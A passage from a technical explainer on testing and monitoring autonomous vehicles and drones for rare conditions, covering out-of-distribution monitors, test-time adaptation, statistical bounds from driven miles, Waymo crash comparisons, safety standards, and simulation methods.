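Adding a class for "anything else" can fail when unfamiliar inputs do not resemble the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but not hamsters, which look more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers. They give autonomous driving as a case where the unfamiliar inputs differ each time, so examples collected in advance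 cannot represent them all.

Other monitors detect a specific cause of failure. Tesla's degradation detection, for example, is designed to detect a blocked view. These monitors are more directly connected to errors, but they do not respond to causes their designers left out.

### What a vehicle can do after an alarm

An alarm improves safety only if the response to it is safer than continuing. Hodge and colleagues therefore include the response in a system's deployment plan, which should define the immediate action, a way to assess the alarm's impact and the steps to correct the underlying problem. Every common response is dangerous in some setting:

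| Response | What it can achieve | Where it can be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Shortens the stopping distance | In fast traffic, where a following vehicle may not slow in time |
| Hand over to the driver | Adds human judgement | When the driver is distracted or has only seconds to react |
| Ask a remote operator | Adds judgement in a driverless vehicle | Without a mobile connection, or when the danger is seconds away |
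| Stop | Removes the vehicle's own speed | On a railway crossing, in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine |
| Land | Ends a flight before the battery runs out | Over a crowd, a road, water or power lines |

Slowing down is usually the mildest response to unfamiliar input. Slowing from 30 to 20 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 105 to 53 metres, assuming a 1-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s². But if a car slows to 15 m/s on a motorway and a lorry is 45 metres behind at 30 m/s, the lorry's driver has three seconds to avoid a collision.

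The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) expresses the common view that a driving system should detect unknown scenarios and hand control to a human. At 30 m/s, a driver who needs ten seconds to look up and understand the scene travels 300 metres before taking over. The human may also make the wrong decision, as the remote assistant did about the school bus in Austin. Robotaxis that wait for remote confirmation can block streets when many need it at once, as apparently happened during the San Francisco power cut.

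A self-driving car that detects unfamiliar input can stop, though this works best on a quiet street. A drone has no equally simple option, because hovering and landing may both depend on the cameras that produced the unfamiliar input. Flying back to base avoids landing at an unknown site but can keep the drone in difficult conditions, such as fog, for longer.

The base rate limits how strong the automatic response should be. If an alarm is right with probability p, responding is worthwhile only when

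p × (harm avoided if the alarm is right) > (harm caused by responding).

At p = 0.19%, the avoided harm must be more than 500 times the harm of the response. Easing off the accelerator may meet this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway almost certainly doesn't. A monitor can therefore trigger mild responses at a low threshold and trigger a stop or landing only when other evidence, such as a disagreement between lidar and camera, supports the alarm.

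### Adapting the model during the drive

A vehicle could adjust its model to the new conditions, known as test-time adaptation, instead of slowing down or stopping. The model receives no correct labels during a drive, so the software needs another signal to show which adjustments help. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines two such signals for networks that turn sensor data directly into a planned path.

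Perception entropy measures how undecided the network is about what it detects. For an output with probability q, it is

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The software averages this over many outputs. The second signal compares the position p̂ that the network planned for the present moment, using an earlier frame, with the vehicle's observed position p. The combined loss is

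average entropy + λ · ‖p̂ − p‖²,

with λ = 1 in the main tests. After each frame, the software does the following:

1. It calculates a small change to the network that should reduce the combined loss.
2. It limits how far each adjusted value can move from a running average of its earlier values.
3. It recalculates the earlier plan with the changed network, and keeps the change only if the plan now agrees better with the observed motion.

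The method adjusts only scaling and offset values in selected layers. In UniAD, one of the driving models tested, these values account for about 30,000 of the 132 million parameters. An update takes 47 milliseconds for UniAD and an average of 20 milliseconds across six models.

When Fang and colleagues applied strong artificial noise to nuScenes images, adaptation reversed on average 36.4% of the resulting increase in position error and 30.0% of the increase in collision rate. Position error is the distance between the planned and recorded positions, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. Adaptation reversed 57.6% and 23.3% of the corresponding increases in artificial fog, and 26.0% and 19.9% in artificial snow. In a test on other data that allowed only one update per scene, it recovered 9.3% of the loss in a combined driving score.

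The results for UniAD show why the method needs both signals and the final check:

| Noisy images, adaptation guided by | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.38 m | 0.95% |
| Entropy only | 1.37 m | 0.83% |
| Observed motion only | 1.29 m | 0.99% |
| Both | 1.25 m | 0.72% |
| Both, without the check in step 3 | 1.28 m | 0.96% |

On clean images, UniAD's position error was 0.94 metres and its collision rate was 0.29%, so most of the loss in performance remained even with the full method.

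Minimizing entropy can reinforce the model's errors, because raising a detection's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 roughly halves its entropy whether the object is a pedestrian or a shadow. Over many frames, such changes can make the network confidently wrong. In one stretch of a test with another model, noise increased the position error. Adaptation without the limits in steps 2 and 3 made this added error 27.5% larger, while the full method reduced it by 25.8%.

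The comparison with observed motion is meant to counter this, but the nuScenes test may overstate its effectiveness in operation. Human drivers controlled the recorded cars, so the network's plan was compared with a competent driver's path. When the network controls the car, a wrong plan moves the car along the wrong path, so plan and motion agree and the comparison reveals little. The comparison also depends on knowing where the car is. With typical errors of 4 metres in position and 10 degrees in heading, adaptation no longer reduced UniAD's position error.

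Fang and colleagues also had five models control a simulated car on ten routes with noisy images. Adaptation raised all five driving scores by 4 to 9 points out of 100. The number of runs with a collision fell from 33 to 28 out of 50, but did not change for two of the models. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because when the researchers had tried several settings, they reported the one with the highest score after adaptation. One model also scored higher on noisy images with adaptation than on clean images without it, which suggests that chance affects the scores.

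In the nuScenes test, the software restored the original network after each scene of about 20 seconds, so the results do not show whether errors would build up over an hour of driving. An adapted network also differs from the one engineers tested before release. Fang and colleagues leave open when a vehicle should start, pause and resume adaptation. A monitor could control this, but its false alarms would then change the network on ordinary roads.

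## How much testing rare conditions require

Engineers test a driving system before release to estimate how often it will fail on the road. The rarer the failure or the condition that causes it, the more testing this estimate takes. Estimating the rate of deaths in dense fog would take far more driving than any fleet can do.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a single failure of some kind. If failures occur independently at a rate of p per mile, the probability of such a run is

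(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn).

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. Setting exp(−pn) to 0.05 gives

p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n,

which is known as the rule of three.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a self-driving fleet must drive to compare its death rate with the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, the fleet must drive 3 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The margin of error of a count k is about 1.96√k, so the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

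Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, because the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Waymo's fleet has since grown enough to shorten that time. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them in the last three months. But it drove most of those miles after Waymo opened its service to the public, so they could not have justified the decision to open it.

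The miles also included at least one death. A June 2026 article on Tucson.com, *Data*, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit and killed the rider. The human death rate includes such crashes regardless of who caused them. With one death, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the required distance rises from 275 million to 435 million miles.

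If dense fog makes up 0.1% of driving, establishing the same bound for fog alone would take 275 million death-free miles in dense fog, or 275 billion miles of ordinary driving. U.S. drivers together cover that distance in about a month, but Waymo's fleet, at about 200 million miles a year, would need almost 1,400 years. Its 271.3 million miles would include about 271,000 in dense fog. If none of those had ended in a death, the upper bound on the death rate in fog would be one per 90,000 miles, about a thousand times the average human rate.

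Engineers can reduce the miles required by testing where the condition is more common. In a valley where 5% of winter miles are foggy, the fleet would need 5.5 billion miles instead of 275 billion. They can also count something more frequent than deaths, since the rule of three applies to encounters as well as miles. A detector that finds 300 pedestrians in fog without a miss has a miss rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the encounters are independent, and 300 frames of one pedestrian on one foggy morning are closer to a single test.

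### What a software update does to the miles already driven

These bounds assume that the car behaves the same way on the next mile as it did on the earlier ones, so strictly speaking, an update resets n to zero. Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after its August 2025 release, and the earlier miles contained no sign of the problem. Engineers can keep some of the earlier evidence if they can show that an update leaves a particular behaviour unchanged. This is hard to show for a neural network, because retraining it on new pictures of fog can also change how it responds to other images.

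The value of new miles also depends on how much confidence the engineers had beforehand. Suppose an update may contain a fault that causes a crash once in 10 million miles, perhaps because it causes one every 10,000 miles in dense fog. If the probability of the fault was c at release, then after n miles without such a crash it is

c · exp(−n / 10 million) / (c · exp(−n / 10 million) + 1 − c).

If earlier tests justified a c of 10%, ten million miles reduce it to 4%. If c was 50%, the same miles reduce it only to 27%. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list similarly argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that strong claims remain hard to prove even after much safe driving. The contributor adds that the simple count is still useful because it exposes claims that would be too optimistic even if nothing ever changed.

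### How Waymo's crash record compares with human drivers

The largest comparison is Waymo's own, which covers its 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, with about 3 compared with the 58 expected at the human rate over the same distance. A count of 3 is compatible with a true average of up to about 9, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

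Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For the human rate, Waymo uses police records and mileage estimates from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's staff developed the method and make the comparison, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

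*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the insurance institute IIHS, makes a more independent comparison. The researchers read the reports of 977 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The mileage data still came from Waymo, and deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective.

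A third method uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a 25.3-million-mile study that the reinsurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police reports, corrected and weighted by district | 82% for injury crashes, 95% for serious ones |
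| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police reports for whole urban areas | 68% for reportable crashes, 81% for injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 88% for property damage, 92% for injury |

All three favour Waymo, but the size of the advantage depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets its cars use and adds unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is closer to the driving its cars do. But Waymo goes too far in a September 2026 post when it calls the data "unequivocal" and claims that at least 841 people avoided injury (Waymo). The 841 is the difference between an estimated number of crashes and a counted one, and it would be about 510 without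 the correction for unreported crashes.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car, so the comparison may mainly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. In the insurance study, the reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent car models, which partly addresses this objection. Koopman, also cited in the Infobae article, argues that overall safety figures can serve as public relations that play down edge cases and minor incidents.

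Another criticism was that Waymo should compare its cars with professional drivers. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported on an analysis that put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire vehicles. The analysis was based on three Waymo crashes, and the researchers later retracted it because of discrepancies in the city's data. The current summary of their report, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, describes Waymo's record as encouraging but calls for more miles in more conditions. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers is still reasonable, although Waymo notes that no public source gives crash and mileage figures for these drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

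Crash rates for companies other than Waymo are unknown because those companies do not publish their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies, a method that works without mileage data but cannot produce crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) adds that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for measuring safety claims.

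### What a good average leaves unknown

The three comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They say much less about rare conditions. Suppose the fleet had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 50 times as many in dense fog, which again makes up 0.1% of its miles. Its average would be

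0.999 × 0.67 + 0.001 × 33.5 = 0.70,

and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%. In the fog itself, the cars would have about nine times as many injury crashes as human drivers have on average.

Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the challenging situations people face. This is convincing for situations its cars encounter every day, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but dense fog and street carnivals are so rare that even frequent failures in them would barely affect the overall crash rate.

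Crash counts for a condition give a crash rate only if the mileage in that condition is known. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. Waymo's crash rate would be the same in the dark as in the light if its cars drove 41% of their miles in the dark, but about twice as high in the dark if they drove only 25% of their miles then. Teoh and colleagues did not have this mileage, and they warn against reading the shares as risks. Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads, too few to draw conclusions about rain.

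Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes no driving in snow, because the cities it covers get no appreciable snowfall. Waymo also lacks the human mileage data needed to adjust for the time of day. The comparison combines all software releases because separating them would make the results less certain. A release that made one rare situation more dangerous would therefore barely change the results.

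### Testing combinations of conditions

Engineers can list rare conditions and test each one instead of waiting for it to occur in ordinary driving, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. Five factors with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of light, give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

Pairwise testing instead covers every combination of values for each pair of factors. The five factors form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations, for a total of 160. Each test covers ten combinations, so 16 tests are enough if no combination is repeated. The table shows one such set. Each cell is a test and gives the road user, what that road user is doing, and the car's speed in mph.

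| | Dry | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Adult, crossing, 20 | Child, moving along the road, 50 | Cyclist, emerging from behind a car, 30 | Deer, standing, 40 |
| Dusk | Child, standing, 30 | Adult, emerging from behind a car, 40 | Deer, moving along the road, 20 | Cyclist, crossing, 50 |
| Night, streetlights | Cyclist, moving along the road, 40 | Deer, crossing, 30 | Adult, standing, 50 | Child, emerging from behind a car, 20 |
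| Night, unlit | Deer, emerging from behind a car, 50 | Cyclist, standing, 20 | Child, crossing, 40 | Adult, moving along the road, 30 |

These tests would reveal a detector that always misses children in fog, or one that always misses deer at 50 mph. They can miss a failure that occurs only when three values are combined. For example, a car might miss children on unlit roads in rain because reflections from the wet road hide small figures. The tests include a child in rain by day, a child on an unlit road in fog, and a cyclist on an unlit road in rain, but not a child on an unlit road in rain. For any three factors, the 16 tests cover only 16 of the 64 combinations, and covering all of them takes at least 64 tests.

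Pairwise testing also misses failures that depend on a factor not on the list, such as an inflatable costume, or on a value between those tested, such as fog thicker than the fog on the test day. It can also miss intermittent failures, since a car that fails in 10% of runs under certain conditions will pass a single run 90% of the time. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 300 runs without a failure for each combination. That is 4,800 runs for the 16 tests and 307,200 for all 1,024 combinations. Simulation can provide this many runs, provided its results match the real world.

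### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, for example because a camera cannot see through glare. It sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A winter street that the detector handles well | Low sun that hides a stopped car from the cameras |
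| Unknown | An untested costume whose wearer the car avoids anyway | A stopped school bus, before anyone knew that a new release would drive past it |

Developers reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use. They also have to search for unknown hazards until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A list of test conditions helps little in that search, because it contains only conditions that somebody has already thought of.

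Good-Turing estimation uses the number of kinds of event seen only once to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. If a fleet has recorded 200 hazardous events and 12 of them are the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 12 / 200, or 6%. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so a new city or a major software update makes it unreliable.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider and asks for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a required mileage or a pass mark. It also requires the developer to check the argument's assumptions against experience on the road. If the developer assumed that the cars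 would encounter dense fog once a year and they encounter it every week, the developer has to revise the case. Waymo also uses a safety case and says it relies on that, not on its crash comparison, to judge whether a release is safe enough.

The operational design domain limits what a company has to prove. A company that excludes dense fog doesn't need evidence that its cars can drive through it safely, but because fog can form during a trip, it does need evidence that they can recognise fog in time and leave the road or stop safely. Excluding conditions also narrows the safety claim. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in places where Waymo has not yet operated, and Waymo's published comparison doesn't cover freeways.

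### International rules for cars and European guidance for aircraft

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One set of rules is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the European Union. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, can adopt into national law.

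GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed Global Technical Regulation, which would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present a safety case. They would also have to monitor the vehicles after release and report on their safety. According to a March 2026 meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, both drafts relied more on these elements than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Draft guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers performance in normal, critical and failure situations and the credibility of simulations.

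This approach largely leaves the manufacturer to work out which rare conditions matter and how much evidence each one needs. That is realistic, since no authority could demand 275 billion miles of driving, but the result then depends on whether the assessors notice a condition that the manufacturer has left out. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* quotes Stefano Ammirati, the motoring federation's advocacy director, as calling the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

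The date the rules take effect is less clear. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, which seems too early for the type-approval rules because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in March 2024 on machine learning in aircraft, including drones. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain for the learned component itself, to show that the training and test data represent that domain completely, and to monitor in flight whether the inputs stay within it. EASA calls a situation an edge case if it is rare in one respect, such as very low light, and a corner case if it is rare in at least two, such as very low light and heavy snow. Developers have to account for both in their data. Pairwise tests could cover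 corner cases that are rare in exactly two respects, but not all those that are rare in three.

The guidance is not binding, and in November 2025 EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications. The guidance covers only systems that assist a person or work together with one, so it would not cover a delivery drone that chooses its landing spot without human involvement.

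## Finding, staging and simulating rare cases

To test a perception system in a rare condition, engineers need examples of that condition, which they can look for in existing recordings, stage on a track or simulate. Recordings show how the condition really looks, but few may contain it. Simulation can supply any number of examples, though a detector may respond differently to a simulated person than to a real one.

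### From one event to a permanent test

Suppose a test car loses track of a person on crutches who is crossing a foggy road. The engineers can turn this event into a permanent test in five steps:

1. They search the fleet's recordings for other people on crutches, to find out whether the software often loses them.
2. Annotators label the results, and the engineers keep some of the recordings out of the training data. A detector that has trained on a recording may pass a test on it and still miss other people on crutches.
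3. They recreate the scene with thinner fog, a faster car or a person without crutches to find out which factor matters.
4. They run the corrected software on the original recording and on the variants.
5. They add these cases to the regression tests, which they repeat for every later software version.

A stored test with a stopped school bus might have revealed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release, but only if the software controlled when the car drove on.

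Large collections of tests produce false alarms. If each of 2,000 tests has a 0.1% chance of failing because of a small timing difference, a sound release fails at least one 86% of the time. The failed test usually passes when repeated, but a release with an intermittent fault could also pass once, so engineers need to repeat the test many times before they dismiss the failure.

### Searching recorded images

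SearchAD, the collection of 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets, measures how well software can search for rare cases. Annotators took eight months to find and label its 90 rare classes, averaging more than a minute per image and spending over 7,000 hours in total. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50.

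Embacher and colleagues tested search programs based on vision-language models. Such a model converts each image into features, which are lists of numbers, and converts a query such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches" into a list of the same kind. The program then ranks the images by the similarity between the query's features q and the image's features v:

similarity = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖).

The best program, NARADIO, computes features for each of 4,096 small patches of an image and scores the image by the patch that best matches the query. A distant person can therefore produce a high score even if the rest of the image shows an ordinary street. Engineers can also search with example pictures, and Embacher and colleagues used five for each class.

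Each ranking's score was its average precision. This is the share of images that are relevant up to the position of each relevant image, averaged over those positions. If a class has three relevant images and they rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the score is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3, or 60%. NARADIO averaged 14.27% over the 90 classes with text queries and 8.31% with picture queries. Its text score was 17.2% for vehicles but only 4.1% for signs.

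If 100 images contain a class, NARADIO's first 100 results include about 18 of them on average, whereas 100 images chosen at random from the roughly 79,000 test images would include about 0.1. The search saves much work but misses most of the examples. Engineers can use it to find training images, but not to show that a rare case is absent from their recordings or to count how often it occurs.

Some of the errors are understandable, such as returning ambulances in a search for medical staff, or dirty windscreens in a search for fog. Further training on SearchAD's labels raised another model's score from 9.14% to 12.06%. However, the test used the same 90 classes as the training, so the gain may be smaller for a class that nobody has labelled, such as people in costume.

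### Tracks, weather chambers and replay

| Method | What engineers control | What it cannot reproduce | How they check agreement with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | Speeds, positions and timing | The variety of real roads and people | Compare sensor readings from dummies and people |
| Fog or rain chamber | Fog density, rainfall and lighting | Long distances and high speeds | Compare visibility, drop sizes and sensor readings with outdoor weather |
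| Log replay | The software version, with identical sensor data | The consequences of a different action by the new software | Run the original software and compare its output with the recorded output |
| Game-engine simulation | Every object and its movement | The full detail of real surfaces, weather and sensor noise | Rebuild a real scene and compare the detector's output on both versions |
| Generated video | The starting scene and the car's path | Physics and events that the model has not learned | Generate the continuation of a real recording and compare it with what happened |

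Engineers can repeat a dangerous crossing on a track without risk to a person by using a dummy. In a test described in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers moved a dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a research van, which a human drove at low speed. But a dummy's legs don't swing when it moves on a cart, so it may be easier or harder to detect than a person walking.

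A fog chamber can reproduce the contrast of a more distant object by using thicker fog. A pedestrian 30 metres away when visibility is 50 metres has the same contrast as one 60 metres away when visibility is 100 metres. But the pedestrian at 30 metres is twice as tall in the image, so the chamber test is easier.

Rain staged indoors can also differ from natural rain. A drop 2 millimetres across has to fall about 5 metres to reach 95% of its final speed. If a low ceiling leaves the drops falling at half their natural speed, there are twice as many drops in the air for the same rainfall rate at the floor.

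Log replay feeds recorded sensor data to new software. It works well for comparing detectors, because each one receives the same images, but less well for testing the whole car. If the new software brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds, the car should be 6 metres behind its recorded position, but the recording shows the view from the old position. The other road users also repeat their recorded movements, even if they would have reacted to the braking. A closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what its sensors record next, needs a simulator or a track.

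### When the simulated scene is unfamiliar to the detector

Simulated scenes often have surfaces that are too clean, edges that are too sharp, and the same few models of people. These differences are a covariate shift for a detector trained on photographs, so a failure in simulation may come from the simulator rather than the rare condition.

Engineers can partly correct for the simulator's own effect on a detector by also testing it in simulated ordinary conditions. If a detector finds 95% of pedestrians in real clear weather, 85% in simulated clear weather and 70% in simulated fog, the simulator accounts for a loss of 10 percentage points and the fog for another 15. These figures are estimates, because the simulated fog may be unrealistic too.

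A useful test of a simulator's validity compares results object by object, because a detector can have the same detection rate on real and simulated objects while missing different ones. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 real objects and 90 of their simulated copies. If the errors are unrelated, it will detect about 18 objects in only one version and miss about one in both. The simulator would then predict the average detection rate correctly but give no information about which objects the detector misses on the road.

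*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulator CARLA to test how weather and obstructions affect the detection of a stop sign. The researchers, from the US standards institute NIST, ran five detectors trained on everyday photographs and averaged their confidence as a simulated car approached the sign at 30 mph. They required this average to be at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, their estimate of its stopping distance on a dry road.

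The first set of tests contained 972 scenes. It combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. Fog and low light had the largest effects. A second set of 1,056 scenes added more severe weather and more ways of hiding or altering the sign. Many scenes caused no difficulty. The table shows some that did:

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally passes 0.75 |
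|---|---|---|
| Ambulance partly hides the sign, clear day | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Ambulance partly hides the sign, rainy night | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Altered colours and texture, clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered colours and texture, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres in one second. If it takes a second to react and detects the sign at 13.5 metres, it reaches the sign just as it begins to brake. The rain results are even worse than they appear, because the study used the dry-road stopping distance, while its formula gives about 51 metres on a wet road.

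Confidence sometimes fell as the car got closer. For the altered sign in clear weather, it dropped from about 0.65 at 35 metres to 0.15 at 32 metres, then rose again. Such a drop would have less effect on a car that keeps a sign in memory after detecting it, as three of the four commercial models tested by Wang and colleagues did.

Vassilev and colleagues checked their findings by driving a real car twice towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, the average confidence was still about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres away. At 10 mph, it passed 0.75 at 28 metres, then fell briefly from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres.

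The real drives confirm that a partly hidden sign can cause late and unstable detection, but they did not include fog, rain or altered signs. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and omits motion blur. One scene they describe as severe sun glare places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where it could not shine into a real camera. The study is useful for choosing which combinations to stage on a track, but the distances it reports should not be applied to a commercial car, which may combine its cameras with a map or lidar.

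### Familiar and shifted versions of the same route

*Fail2Drive* reduces the problem of unrealistic images by simulating both sides of the comparison. *Fail2Drive* contains 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA situation, and the other changes one feature, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The location and traffic stay the same. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formula for the relative change:

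100 × (shifted score − familiar score) / familiar score.

Seven learned driving models lost an average of 22.8% of their success rate. The table shows the four strongest and a rule-based program that receives exact information from the simulator:

| Driving model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, shifted | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22% |
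| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −31% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −20% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −32% |
| PDMLite-F2D | Exact simulator data and hand-written rules | 97.0% | 95.3% | −2% |

The rule-based program shows that the shifted routes are solvable, although its developers had extended it to handle them. PlanT 2.0 had the largest relative loss even though it receives the exact position of every object, so perception was not the only problem. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, its combined score for driving quality and success fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to go around cones rather than anything that blocks the lane.

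The drop in score also depended on the kind of change. The average combined score of the four strongest models fell by 7% when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, by 34% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when they had to behave in a new way, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In one such case, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed, which is an error of action. All four models failed another test, in which a wall stood across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. TransFuser++ failed even though its lidar could measure the wall.

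A model can have a small relative loss and still be unsafe. Another model, Orion, lost only 11.5%, but it succeeded on just 46% of the shifted routes, down from 52%. Pairing also doesn't fully isolate the effect of an unfamiliar appearance, since some of the shifted routes require a different action. Because most of the models were trained in CARLA, the results measure how much they depend on CARLA's usual objects and layouts. A model trained on real roads may have different weaknesses.

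### Generated video and missing collisions

A driving world model is a network that generates what a car's sensors would record next if the car followed a given path. Waymo introduced one in February 2026 and says it runs its driving software through complex situations over billions of simulated miles before its cars encounter them on the road. In one demonstration, the simulation starts as a replay of a real event, then switches to generated camera and lidar images as the car avoids a vehicle driving the wrong way. Unlike log replay, the model can generate images along a path the car did not take in the original recording.

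A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that the model "allows us to explore situations that were never directly observed by our fleet." These situations are the hardest to check because there is no real recording to compare with the simulation. The account comes from the company, and a demonstration of one scene does not show how often the simulated and real cars would behave alike.

The survey *World Models* (2026) lists the usual measures of generated video quality. Fréchet Video Distance compares the statistics of generated and real videos, while another measure compares their frames pixel by pixel when both videos follow the same path. Neither directly measures whether the generated video shows the important event correctly. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 30 tall covers less than 0.2% of a 512-by-320-pixel image, so the pedestrian could vanish from the video with little effect on a pixel-by-pixel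 score.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam images recorded shortly before real crashes. The models often made the more serious error of generating a future without a collision. Almost all their training recordings ended safely, even when a situation looked dangerous, so they contained few examples of how a crash develops. A planner that uses such a model to compare possible paths may rate a dangerous path as safe.

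The researchers trained a new model on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from dashcam accident videos, 6,194 of which showed a crash. They gave extra weight to errors near other road users. They report that the model predicted collisions more faithfully and seldom predicted false ones in routine driving. They tested for false collisions partly on 50 harmless clips from the accident collection, because a model trained on these videos might learn to predict a crash whenever an image looks like dashcam footage.

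The new model also chose between possible paths in the recordings with the dummy, which it had not trained on. This is useful evidence that it can work with an unfamiliar camera. But the van slowed and stopped in these recordings, so there was no real collision to compare with a generated one. About 40% of the original training clips showed a crash, a far larger share than on any road, so the share of generated futures with a collision is not a sound estimate of real risk.

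### Importance sampling

Engineers can test rare conditions far more often than they occur and still estimate the failure rate on the road, if they correct for the difference. In importance sampling, p(x) is the probability of a situation x on the road and q(x) is its probability in the tests. Each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that failed,

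where n is the total number of runs. In this example, half of 1,000 simulated drives take place in dense fog:

| Condition | Share on the road, p | Share in the tests, q | Weight, p/q | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
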